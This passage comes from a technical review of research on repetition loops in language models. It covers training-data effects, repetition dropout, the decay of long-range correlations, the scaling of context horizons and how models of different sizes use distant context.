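B is the table without the end column, and tr(B²ᵏ) is the sum of each word's chance of returning to itself after 2k steps, enough to go around a loop of k words twice. The denominator uses ζn, the average number of words that can follow a word, which is 3 here. R is 0.64 for the table above and 0.46 for the even version.

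The general argument is weaker than the example. The paper proves an upper bound on R that gets looser as inflow rises, and concludes that high-inflow words cause repetition. A looser bound allows more repetition but doesn't require it. To extend the result to models with long contexts, the paper assumes that the rest of the context adds only small, independent random changes to the table. Self-reinforcement breaks that assumption, because every copy in the context changes the probabilities in the same direction.

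The paper's remedy is to merge frequent pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens before training. On Wikipedia text, the share of repeated n-grams was 15.6% with this method and 19.5% with top-p sampling, when every method was tuned to give output about as predictable as human writing. In the paper's sample of the improved output, the claim that a battalion took part in Operation Iraqi Freedom in 1971 still appears four times, with only small changes.

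### Training on more and less repetitive text

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li and colleagues tested how repetition in the training text affects repetition in a model's output. They sorted the text in each of five collections (Wikipedia, web pages, court opinions, biomedical papers and scientific preprints) by rep-2, divided each collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a separate GPT-2 on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. Their output also repeated more than ten times as much as the training text.

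Sorting training text by repetition probably also sorts it by subject and style, so the correlation doesn't prove that repetition is the cause. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B's output had a rep-2 of 48%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a rep-2 of 5.5%, lowered this to 15%, while fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia, with a rep-2 of 10.3%, raised it to 54%. Instruction tuning may therefore reduce loops partly because the answers it uses contain little repetition, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. In the OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then levelled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot.

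Repetition dropout gives stronger evidence because it doesn't change the training text. During training, the software finds every n-gram that occurs more than once in a passage and, with probability 0.6, hides all its occurrences from the attention heads. The model then has to predict the next words without attending to those n-grams. As a control, Li and colleagues hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives rep-2 under greedy decoding.

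| Training text | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated n-grams hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 47.1% | 38.3% | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Court opinions | 51.7% | 38.8% | 10.2% | 2.8% |
| Web pages | 74.0% | 63.4% | 25.2% | 4.5% |

The comparison with random tokens rules out the explanation that any disturbance to training would have worked as well. The training text is just as repetitive as before, and the model still has to predict the repeated words, but it loses practice in using an earlier occurrence to predict a later one. The experiment therefore points to learned copying as the link between repetitive text and repetitive output.

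Losing that practice raised perplexity by 28–33%. To see where copying helps, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs from Wikipedia. About half were grammatical (determiners and conjunctions, for example), a quarter belonged to the passage's theme, and a quarter were stock expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence from an ordinary GPT-2 noticeably lowered the probability it gave the theme words but hardly affected the others. Models apparently learn to copy mainly because passages repeat their topic words.

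Guan and Huang also changed the data, and got an even larger effect. They trained GPT-2 on three kinds of text, with 20,000 examples of each, and counted the greedy continuations that ended in loops. After training on ordinary Wikipedia passages, 60% of the continuations looped. With passages made of 30 unrelated sentences, which repeated common words more often, 96% did. When they chose the unrelated sentences so that any five neighbouring sentences shared at most one token, usually the full stop, only 1.7% looped. But this last kind of text is very unnatural. A word that has just appeared is almost certain not to appear in the next few sentences, so the model could learn to avoid repeats altogether. The result shows how closely a model follows the repetition in its training text, but not how much of the looping in ordinary models comes from that repetition.

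### Whether the other explanations reduce to the data

Li and colleagues also argue that repetition in the data underlies the rival explanations. In their view, the remedies based on inflow, the loss and self-reinforcement all work by penalising learning from repeated words. They tested this by applying two of the remedies only to repeated words, and then to the same number of random words. ScaleGrad, the method from *Straight to the Gradient*, is related to unlikelihood training and pushes the model towards words not yet in the context.

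| Method | Share of training words affected | Rep-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0% | 47.1% |
| Merging all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.9% |
| Merging only the repeated ones | 8.1% | 43.6% |
| Merging random ones | 8.1% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad on all earlier words | 100% | 12.5% |
| ScaleGrad on repeated words | 19.0% | 17.5% |
| ScaleGrad on random earlier words | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The argument works fairly well for inflow. Merging only the repeated pairs affected about a quarter as many words as merging all pairs but had about two-thirds of the effect, and merging random pairs made repetition worse. The argument works less well for the loss. ScaleGrad reduced repetition by 24 percentage points when applied to random words and by 30 when applied to repeated words, so most of the benefit didn't depend on choosing the repeated words. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the random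 version as ineffective by comparison.

On self-reinforcement, they point out that theme words in real text are already more probable on their second appearance than on their first, and that models trained with repetition dropout don't fall into endless loops. Their evidence on endless loops consists of sample texts, not measurements of how probabilities change with each repetition.

Li and colleagues' strongest argument against blaming the loss is that models trained with repetition dropout used the ordinary loss and still repeated little, so the ordinary loss is not enough to cause heavy repetition. But repetitive data is not enough either, because Welleck and colleagues' sequence-level training removed most of the repetition while leaving the Wikipedia text unchanged and penalising only loops that the model itself had written. Li and colleagues compared their method only with the token-level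 form of unlikelihood training, so their experiments don't show that their explanation covers the sequence-level form. The two sets of results are consistent if repetitive text teaches a model to copy and the ordinary loss never corrects the model for copying itself.

### The same corpus, different models

Li and colleagues did most of their experiments with one kind of network, GPT-2. If the training text alone determined how much a model repeats itself, different networks trained on the same text should repeat themselves about equally. Vera Zúñiga checked this with the two-token test, in which a model predicts each token from only the previous two. The test covered four small models of similar size, all trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the random starts ended in a single repeating token, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo and none in RWKV or Mamba.

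RWKV and Mamba carry a running memory forward instead of using ordinary attention, but GPT-Neo has the same basic design as Pythia, so the type of network doesn't explain the split. Size doesn't explain it either, since the share was 37–80% in Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters and never above about 5% in GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion. Both families tended to produce a line break, but Pythia then repeated it while GPT-Neo went on to other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token the models reach, and that something else determines whether they keep repeating it.

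The models also differ in their training schedules and other details, any of which could be the cause. The test is far from normal writing, since nine tokens of preceding text can be enough to change the result, and nobody has established how it relates to loops in longer texts. It also only observes finished models, so it can't refute the experiment in which Li and colleagues changed the training and measured the effect. It does suggest that the training text and the number of parameters don't fully determine how much a model repeats itself.

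### Repeated words and repeated documents

A corpus can be repetitive because words recur within a passage or because whole documents appear in it many times. Repeated words help induction heads form, but repeated documents can damage them.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small models on artificial text with the word-pair statistics of real web pages. They varied how often a word reappeared, as "the" does in *the keeper opened the*, and how often the word that followed it the first time ("keeper") followed it again. When 10% of tokens were reappearances, induction heads formed if the same word followed at least 30% of the time, but not if it followed 10% or 20% of the time. When the same word followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often words reappeared. On real web text,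 they failed to form when only 30% of the training passages contained a repeated word pair, or when the passages were 16 tokens long or shorter. Model size made no difference to when they formed.

This suggests that passages with more reliable repetition in Li and colleagues' data may have built stronger copying heads, which then produced the loops. This is a conjecture, because Li and colleagues measured repetition in the output, Aoyama and colleagues measured the heads, and neither study measured both.

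Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest made up of many copies of a small sample. When 0.1% of the data was repeated 100 times, making up a tenth of the training, a model with 800 million parameters performed only about as well as a model half its size. Repeating the sample a few times or a very large number of times did little harm. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the damage peaks where the model can just manage to memorise the sample and uses up much of its capacity doing so.

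Repeated training data harmed copying most. The copying test measured a model's loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, written out 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated the most harmful number of times, models copied only as well as models a third of their size, while their loss on ordinary text was at worst that of a model about 15% smaller. Normally each copy of the paragraph is easier to predict than the one before, but with that number of repeats in training, the loss stopped falling from copy to copy. Induction heads also became worse at finding earlier matches in the text.

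That falling loss is the same effect as self-reinforcement, so duplicate documents might even make a model less prone to verbatim loops, though Hernandez and colleagues didn't test this. There is therefore little reason to expect that removing duplicates from a corpus will cure repetition. In the two-token test, Vera Zúñiga found self-repeating tokens from 46% of starts in Pythia-410M and 43% in a version trained on The Pile with near-duplicates removed. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller corpus ran out before training ended, so the second model trained on almost half of it again.

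## Why short-range patterns are learned before long-range ones

A common explanation for repetition in small models is that they rely on nearby words. Part of the reason is language itself, in which nearby words usually predict the next word better than distant ones do. Training therefore rewards a model more for learning short-range patterns, and how much more depends on how quickly the connection between two words weakens with distance.

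### How quickly the connection weakens

Mutual information measures the connection. It is the average number of bits that knowing one token saves in describing another. For two tokens d positions apart,

$$I(d)=\sum_{a,b}P_d(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{P_d(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where P_d(a, b) is the probability of finding token a at one position and token b d positions later. If the two tokens are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero.

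In an invented language with only two words, "sea" and "shore", each word is the same as the one before it with probability 0.9. Knowing a word saves 0.53 bits in describing its neighbour. Words ten positions apart match 55% of the time, hardly more often than by chance, so knowing one saves only 0.008 bits in describing the other. The correlation, here the chance of a match minus the chance of a mismatch, is 0.8^d for words d positions apart.

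This language is a Markov process because each word depends only on the one before it, as in the bigram model. Lin and Tegmark (2017), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, proved that mutual information in a Markov process falls exponentially with distance if the process is irreducible and aperiodic. Irreducible means that every word can eventually lead to every other word, and aperiodic means that words don't recur at fixed intervals. The bigram model built from *the cat saw the dog and the dog saw the cat* is periodic, because "the" recurs at every third word. Any word in its output is therefore enough to determine which later positions hold "the", however distant they are, so the mutual information never falls below 1.58 bits.

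The proof rests on what happens to the influence of a word as the text goes on. If the current word is a, the probability that word b comes d steps later is approximately

$$\mu_b+\lambda^d A_{ab}$$

where μ_b is the overall frequency of b, A_ab depends on the two words, and λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of next-word probabilities. Under the two conditions, λ is smaller than 1 in size, and in the two-word language it is 0.8. Every step therefore multiplies whatever influence the first word has left by λ. Mutual information falls faster than correlation, as λ^(2d).

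In real text, by contrast, Lin and Tegmark found that the mutual information between characters falls roughly as a power of the distance between them. They measured it in 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, a French collection and articles from the magazine *Slate*. The table compares the correlation in the two-word language with a power law. The exponent, 0.88, comes from *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), which measured correlations between tokens in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

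| Distance in tokens | Exponential, 0.8^d | Power law, d^−0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 0.03 |

The power-law and exponential curves are almost equal at a distance of ten tokens, but at fifty the power law is more than two thousand times higher. Doubling the distance always multiplies the power-law correlation by the same factor, here 0.54. Exponential decay multiplies the correlation by 0.8 for each extra token, so it shrinks by a factor of 70,000 between 50 and 100 tokens. Distant words in real text therefore keep some predictive value, although each has far less than a neighbouring word.

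An n-gram model with a long enough memory could in principle reproduce the slow decay over any chosen range, but Lin and Tegmark point out that its table of probabilities would be impossibly large. With only four symbols and a memory of 1,000 symbols, the table would need about 10⁶⁰² entries. A neural model with a limited window is formally a Markov process, like an n-gram model, but this matters little for texts that fit in the window.

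### Disputes about the decay

The evidence for a power law depends on the text and the method. In Lin and Tegmark's data, most of the long-range information seemed to come from formatting code in the Wikipedia sample and from poems in the French sample. Other early studies assigned numbers to letters arbitrarily. A later comparison of Bible translations showed that the measured exponent changed with both the numbering and the language.

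Mikhaylovskiy and Churilov (2023), in *Autocorrelations Decay in Texts and Applicability Limits of Language Models*, avoided the arbitrary code by giving each word an embedding and averaging the cosine between words a fixed distance apart. They used seven long works, including *Moby-Dick* and *War and Peace*, in several languages and at distances of up to 40,000 words. A power law fitted the decay in similarity better than an exponential in almost every case. For the English translation of *Don Quixote*, the average error was 20% for the power law and 44% or 66% for the exponential, depending on the embeddings. The exponents for that book agreed fairly well across five languages, ranging from 0.64 to 0.88. When they shuffled the words of one book, the regular decay disappeared.

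Over shorter ranges, however, an exponential or logarithmic curve sometimes fitted slightly better. So the case for a power law is strongest at long distances, and the alternatives can be hard to tell apart over a few tens of words. Exponents from different studies aren't directly comparable, because some researchers measure characters, some measure word meanings and some count pairs of tokens.

Researchers also disagree about where the slow decay comes from. Lin and Tegmark attribute it to hierarchy. A context-free grammar generates text from the top down, as when a story divides into scenes, the scenes into sentences and the sentences into words. Two words are related through the smallest unit that contains both. If every unit divides in two, doubling the distance between two words adds only about two branches to the path that joins them, one up and one down. If 74% of the correlation survives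 each branch, doubling any distance multiplies the correlation by 0.74², or about 0.55, which gives a power law with an exponent of about 0.87. Kühn and Rosenow use the same tree structure to explain why correlations in their artificial languages followed a power law at every sampling temperature they tried.

In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested whether the grammar of real sentences has the properties this explanation depends on. They analysed the grammatical trees of about a million sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, then did the same for Wikipedia and Japanese text. Correlation did not fall exponentially along the branches. The distance between words also did not grow exponentially with the length of the path between them in the tree, because English trees lean heavily to the right instead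 of dividing evenly. Sentence grammar is therefore a poor explanation for the power law. The organisation of whole texts into paragraphs and chapters might still explain it, but Nakaishi and colleagues say that existing collections with this structure marked are too small to test the idea.

### How much context a prediction needs

The amount of text a model needs varies from one prediction to the next, so averages over pairs of words don't determine it. Predicting a character's name may depend on a single distant sentence, while predicting the word after "in spite" takes almost no other context. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much context individual predictions need, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

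They define the minimal context length of a prediction as the smallest number of final tokens, ℓ, from which the model still predicts the true next token t correctly and confidently:

$$\text{MCL}=\min\{\ell:\ \text{top token}=t\ \text{ and }\ p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}\ge 0.2\}$$

Here p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the probabilities of the model's two most likely tokens. Suppose a model can predict "Robert" confidently from the last 64 tokens of a story but not from the last 48. If the context grows 16 tokens at a time, the minimal context length is 64.

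Vakilian and colleagues measured how much of the preceding text a language model's predictions need. They tested 100 positions in each of 100 documents from six collections, three of shorter texts (news, Wikipedia articles and amateur fiction) and three of long ones (government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters). They started with the last 32 tokens and extended the context in steps of 16 or 64, using the attention mechanism to hide everything earlier. In the long documents, where the full context was 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75% to 80% of the tested predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. The number of predictions fell steeply as the required length grew, but some needed thousands of tokens.

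The figure covers only tokens that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full context, because Vakilian and colleagues excluded the rest. The filter is reasonable, since researchers can't measure how much of a document was necessary for a prediction if the model fails even with the whole document. But it leaves out positions where several words would fit, which are common in fiction, and tokens that depend on distant text the model fails to use. Both omissions probably make language look more local than it is. On the other hand, the search starts at 32 tokens, so it can't distinguish a prediction that needs two words from one that needs thirty.

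A version of the measure that doesn't require the true next token gives less extreme results. It finds the shortest context that gives nearly the same next-token probabilities as the full text, after a decoding rule such as top-p has removed unlikely tokens. Short contexts are still enough most often if the match can be loose, but the required lengths are spread much more evenly if it must be close, except with greedy decoding, which uses only the most likely token. Distant text can therefore change which alternatives are plausible even when it doesn't change the most likely token. This matters for stories, where sampling often picks one of the alternatives.

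### Boosting the words that depend on distant text

If most training predictions depend on nearby words, a model may learn to give too much weight to them. Vakilian and colleagues designed a decoding method, TaBoo (short for "Targeted Boosting"), to correct such a bias. At each step it does the following:

1. It computes the next-token probabilities twice, once from the full context and once from the last 32 tokens, and applies top-p with p = 0.9 to both.
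2. It measures the distance between the two distributions. If the distance is below a threshold, distant text makes little difference, and the method changes nothing.
3. Otherwise, it finds every token whose probability is at least 0.05 higher with the full context.
4. It multiplies the full-context probabilities of those tokens by a factor λ, rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, and samples.

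Suppose a story mentioned a sealed letter several pages ago and has now reached "The keeper opened the". The last two columns of this invented example use λ = 2.

| Next word | Last 32 tokens only | Full context | After boosting, before rescaling | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| box | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| letter | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

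TaBoo compares a model's predictions with the same model's predictions from less text, so unlike contrastive decoding, it needs no second model. It makes no adjustment at steps where the recent text is sufficient. Context-aware decoding, an older method, makes a similar comparison but adjusts every token at every step.

Vakilian and colleagues tested the methods on questions about long passages. NarrativeQA's questions are about stories, and HotpotQA's require facts from several places. The scores, out of 100, measure the word overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, averaged over five sampled answers.

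| Model | NarrativeQA: top-p | Context-aware | TaBoo | HotpotQA: top-p | Context-aware | TaBoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 16.1 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24.0 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 33.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 25.7 | 34.3 | 35.3 | 33.0 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 33.6 | 36.6 | 38.5 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 63.2 |

TaBoo beat ordinary top-p sampling in every case, including on a third set of questions. That fits a bias towards nearby text, but boosting a few tokens also makes sampling less random, which could explain the gains because it helps when a question has one right answer. The scores for the best of the five answers partly support this second explanation. On HotpotQA, TaBoo's best answers were slightly worse than those of ordinary top-p for three of the four models, so some of the average gain may come from giving the same good answer more often.

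None of these tests measured repetition, and the method isn't an obvious remedy for it. In a short verbatim loop, the last 32 tokens contain several copies, so both distributions should favour the loop and TaBoo should not affect it. If the repeated passage is longer than 32 tokens, only the full context contains the earlier copy, so the full context would raise the probability of the copy's next token and TaBoo would boost it further. The method is more promising for keeping a story consistent with its earlier events, though nobody has tested it for that.

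### How far back a given amount of data reaches

The slow decay of correlations also limits how quickly a model can learn to use distant words. Cagnetta and colleagues derive this limit from the amount of text needed to distinguish a weak connection from chance. Suppose two words would appear ten positions apart 1% of the time by chance, but a real connection raises this to 1.05%. In 10,000 tokens, one expects about 105 such pairs instead of 100, and random variation of about 10 pairs hides the difference. In a million tokens, one expects 10,500 instead of 10,000, and the random variation is only about 100, so the connection can be detected.

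To apply this to a whole vocabulary, they start from a table of how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs n positions apart than it would by chance:

$$C_{\mu\nu}(n)=P(X_i=\mu,\,X_{i+n}=\nu)-P(\mu)\,P(\nu)$$

The largest singular value of this table measures the strength of its strongest pattern, and it falls with distance roughly as n^(−β). When someone estimates the table from P tokens of training text, the sampling noise is proportional to P^(−1/2). The model can begin to use tokens at distance n once the pattern is stronger than the noise. The greatest usable distance, n*, is therefore where the two are equal:

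$$(n^*)^{-\beta}\propto P^{-1/2}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n^*\propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

The prediction horizon is how many tokens back a model can look and still improve its prediction. It grows as the amount of data to the power 1/(2β), which is about 0.57 for TinyStories, where β is 0.88. Ten times the data therefore makes the horizon about 3.7 times as long, and a horizon ten times as long requires nearly 60 times the data. Short-range patterns are learned first because their correlations are stronger and stand out from the noise with less text.

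How much the horizon grows with more data depends on how correlations decay. If they fell as 0.8^n, as in the two-word language, ten times the data would add only about five tokens to the horizon rather than multiply it, however much data the model already had.

The horizon in turn predicts how the loss falls as the training text grows. Let H_n be the lowest average loss that any model could reach using the previous n tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues found that H_n approaches its final value, H_∞, roughly as n^(−γ). If a model can use only n* tokens, its loss can't fall below H at that distance. Substituting the horizon into the power law gives

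$$\text{loss}-H_\infty\propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The table gives the measured exponents for TinyStories and for the Wikipedia collection WikiText-103, and what the theory predicts from them.

| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Decay of correlations, β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Gain from longer context, γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Growth of the horizon with ten times the data | 3.7 times | 3.4 times |
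| Predicted loss exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Excess loss left after ten times the data | 65% | 72% |

Cagnetta and colleagues compared these predictions with GPT-2-style and Llama-style models that they trained from scratch on different amounts of text. The slopes of the measured loss curves agreed with the predictions within the margins of error, over nearly the whole usable range for TinyStories and all of it for WikiText-103. The researchers also separated the loss by the number of previous tokens available, n. The models needed more data to get the full benefit of longer contexts. When the researchers divided the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplied the loss by n^γ, the separate curves fell almost on top of each other. This is stronger evidence for the theory than a single matching slope, because the curves visibly separate if β or γ is wrong. For a Llama-style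 model on TinyStories, however, a β of 0.6 to 0.7 aligned the curves better than the measured 0.88.

The prediction depends partly on trained models. Counting can give β but not γ, because there are far too many possible contexts to count. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated γ from the losses of the model trained on the most data. They got similar values from several kinds of network, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

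The theory also assumes that once words at a given distance become usable, the model quickly learns to use them. Otherwise, poor use of nearby words could account for most of the loss even after more distant words became usable. On TinyStories, the remaining errors for contexts of up to 12 tokens did shrink faster than the overall loss. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for n-gram models, which need separate examples of each long context.

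The main limitation is range, since even with the most data used in these experiments, the horizon was only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Correlations in WikiText-103 follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, and the theory uses only the first. If the TinyStories law continued unchanged, a thousand times more data would extend a horizon of 30 tokens to about 1,500, but nobody has established that it does. The noise threshold also may not be an absolute barrier, since a different kind of network learned artificial languages faster than this theory predicts.

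The law also concerns the amount of training data, not the size of the model. The models in these experiments were large enough that size did not limit them. A small model trained on trillions of tokens could still miss long-range patterns for different reasons.

Text beyond a neural model's short horizon can still change its predictions, even though it doesn't improve them on average, so the proof that n-gram models must loop doesn't apply. A short horizon explains a loss of coherence more naturally than it explains verbatim loops, because nothing the model has learned connects the current sentence to what happened pages earlier. In a verbatim loop, the relevant text is usually very close, and the model relies on it too heavily.

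### What models learn first

The horizon law compares models trained on different amounts of text. Other researchers have followed individual models during training and found a similar order.

Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested how closely simple counts from the training text could reproduce a model's predictions. Each rule in the study uses these counts to predict the next token from up to seven of the most recent tokens, each of which it keeps, drops or replaces with a wildcard. For the context "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows that exact phrase in the training text. Another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog", and a third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and counts what follows "the", any word, and "dog". With seven tokens there are 378 rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to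 the model's.

Nguyen studied a model with 160 million parameters trained on TinyStories, and measured the distance between its predictions and the best rule of each length at several points in training. At first the predictions moved closer to the rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules that use four tokens or fewer but kept moving closer to those that use six or seven. The model apparently learned short patterns first, then replaced them with longer ones where those worked better.

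At the end of training, the best rule's most likely token matched the model's top choice in 79% of predictions on TinyStories. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68%. The next table shows how agreement on TinyStories grows with rule length. It uses a slightly different measure of closeness, which gives 78% at seven tokens. "Longest match" is a single fixed rule that always uses the longest run of recent tokens found in the training text.

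| Tokens of context allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all the rules | 30.0% | 44.8% | 54.3% | 62.4% | 68.8% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Longest match | 30.0% | 42.5% | 48.7% | 52.7% | 54.6% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

Nguyen chose the rule for each prediction after seeing what the model had predicted, so the method doesn't show that the model uses only seven tokens for four predictions in five. With hundreds of rules available, some will match by luck. The longest-match rule, which is fixed in advance, matched the model's predictions only 57% of the time. Which short pattern the model follows may also depend on the rest of the story. Nguyen therefore calls the rules a description of the predictions rather than an explanation.

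A model can also lose some of the short-range knowledge it has learned. When Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on TinyStories for too long, it began to memorise the training text, and its loss on new stories rose. Its predictions from only the last few tokens got worse even on the training stories. Nguyen suggests that memorising long passages took up capacity the model had been using for shorter patterns.

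The rules stop at seven tokens, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found the same order over much longer distances. They recorded the loss of individual tokens in a fixed set of texts while a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss of a single token usually stayed high for a while, dropped within a fairly short period and then stayed low. They described each drop with an S-shaped curve:

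$$\ell(t)=\ell_{\text{after}}+\Delta\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\lambda(t-\tau))\bigr],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here t is the training step, Δ is the size of the drop, λ is its sharpness, and τ, the middle of the drop, is the token's learning time. Each token's drop came at a similar time in runs with different random seeds, so the order isn't an accident of one run. Many tokens were learned early and progressively fewer were learned late, which is how thousands of separate drops can add up to a smooth curve.

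Wang and colleagues then measured how much context the model needed to reach 90% of its full-context performance on each token. The average learning time rose steadily with this length, up to tokens that needed more than 256 tokens of context. The tests of the horizon law covered only a few tens of tokens and used simple stories, while the training text here was a large industrial mixture of web pages, books, mathematics and code.

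Rare tokens were also learned later than common ones, and tokens in code and reasoning were learned later than those in books and general web text. Wang and colleagues compared each property with learning time separately, so the trend with distance doesn't show how much of the delay comes from distance alone. A rare name, for example, may need a long context and also appear in few training examples. The horizon law gives a reason to expect some effect of distance, because weaker correlations take more text to detect.

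These experiments measured how well the models predicted existing text, not what they wrote. A model stopped early in training would have learned many short patterns and few of the long-range ones that could hold a story together. It would not necessarily loop more, because looping depends both on how far back the model can use earlier text and on how strongly it copies its own output.

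## What a small model gets from distant context

People often say that small language models repeat themselves or lose track of a story because they rely on nearby words. "Small" can mean three things here. The model may have few parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. It may have been trained on little text, which by the horizon law limits how far back it can make use of context. Or it may have a short context window, so that text before the window never reaches the network.

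Many small models also have short context windows. GPT-2-small, for example, has 117 million parameters and a window of 1,024 tokens. If it misnames a character who last appeared 2,000 tokens earlier, the window is enough to explain the mistake, so the mistake is not evidence about the effect of having few parameters.

A model with a longer context window doesn't necessarily use the extra text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that, in a test of more than ten models, most could rarely make effective use of more than half the context length their developers claimed.

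Training with a longer window can also make a small model worse at short texts. For *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books and changed only the window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. They tested the models on short passages and questions. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192 tokens and answered quiz questions best with one of about 2,048. Performance fell beyond those lengths, and the pattern was the same at every model size. Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that training does less to store a fact in a model's parameters when the model can find that fact in the context. Their tests contained no long texts, so they don't measure how much a long window helps a model write a long story. The improvement up to 8,192 tokens suggests that training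 with a very short window harms a model even on short texts.

### Loss by position

Researchers can test how a model's size affects its use of context by training models of different sizes on the same text with the same context window, then measuring the loss at each position. The tenth token has nine tokens of context and the thousandth has 999, so the fall in loss along the text shows how much each model gains from more context.

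In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured the loss at each token position for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and windows of 1,024 tokens. For a model of a given size, the loss fell roughly as a power of the position. Larger models had lower losses at every position except the first, where there is no context to use, and their losses fell by a larger proportion each time the amount of context doubled.

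*Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (2023) found the same trend in models with much longer context windows. In its 70-billion-parameter model, each doubling of the context reduced the part of the loss that context can remove to about 70% of its previous size, and the reduction was smaller in smaller models. These two results are the best evidence from loss measurements that models with few parameters get less from distant text.

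Olsson and colleagues measured almost the same thing and found no such difference. They subtracted the loss at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th, and the result was about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The large models were better at every position, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens. The results were similar for other choices of position, though with some of them the small models improved slightly more. This held once a model had trained long enough to form induction heads, the copying heads described earlier.

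The findings can both be true because an exponent measures the proportional fall in loss, while a subtraction measures the absolute fall. Suppose a small model has a loss of 4.00 at the 50th token and an exponent of 0.05, while a large model has a loss of 3.00 and an exponent of 0.068. By the 500th token, the small model's loss is 3.57 and the large model's is 2.57. Both losses have fallen by 0.43, which is 11% for the small model and 14% for the large one.

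The absolute fall is easier to interpret when comparing how much models benefit from context. In this example, a fall of 0.43 means that the extra context made the true next token about 1.5 times as probable on average for both models. Olsson and colleagues add that the same fall may be harder for a large model to achieve, because it has already predicted the easier tokens well. They suggest that large models get more out of the first few tokens partly because they know more about the world. For example, a model that has stored the capital of Mongolia doesn't need an earlier paragraph naming it to complete "The capital of Mongolia is".

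Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, extended the context one token at a time, up to 1,023 tokens, and measured how much each added token changed the predictions of GPT-2-small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6.1 billion parameters. The most distant tokens accounted for a smaller share of the change in the larger models than in the smallest. The test covered only eight documents, and a change in a prediction isn't always an improvement, but the trend is the opposite of what we would expect if small models simply ignored distant words.

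A network's architecture also matters, and a small model with attention can make better use of distant text than a larger model without it. Kaplan and colleagues compared their models with LSTMs, an older design that passes a running summary from token to token instead of using attention. With the same training text and window, the LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as attention models of the same size but couldn't match them on later ones. *Beyond the Utterance* (2026) cites an earlier finding that LSTMs benefit from about 200 previous tokens but are insensitive to word order beyond the last 50. In *L²M* (2025), a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters predicted early tokens less well than a 790-million-parameter Mamba model, which also carries a running memory, but caught up at later positions.

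Kaplan and colleagues also trained some models with a context window of only eight tokens. Even modestly sized ones predicted the earliest tokens better than the largest model with a window of 1,024, because they could devote all their capacity to short contexts. Using long contexts evidently takes some capacity, and a small model has less to spare.

### Finding one fact far back

Retrieval tests measure a more specific ability than average loss does. The tester hides a fact in a long text and asks the model for it at the end.

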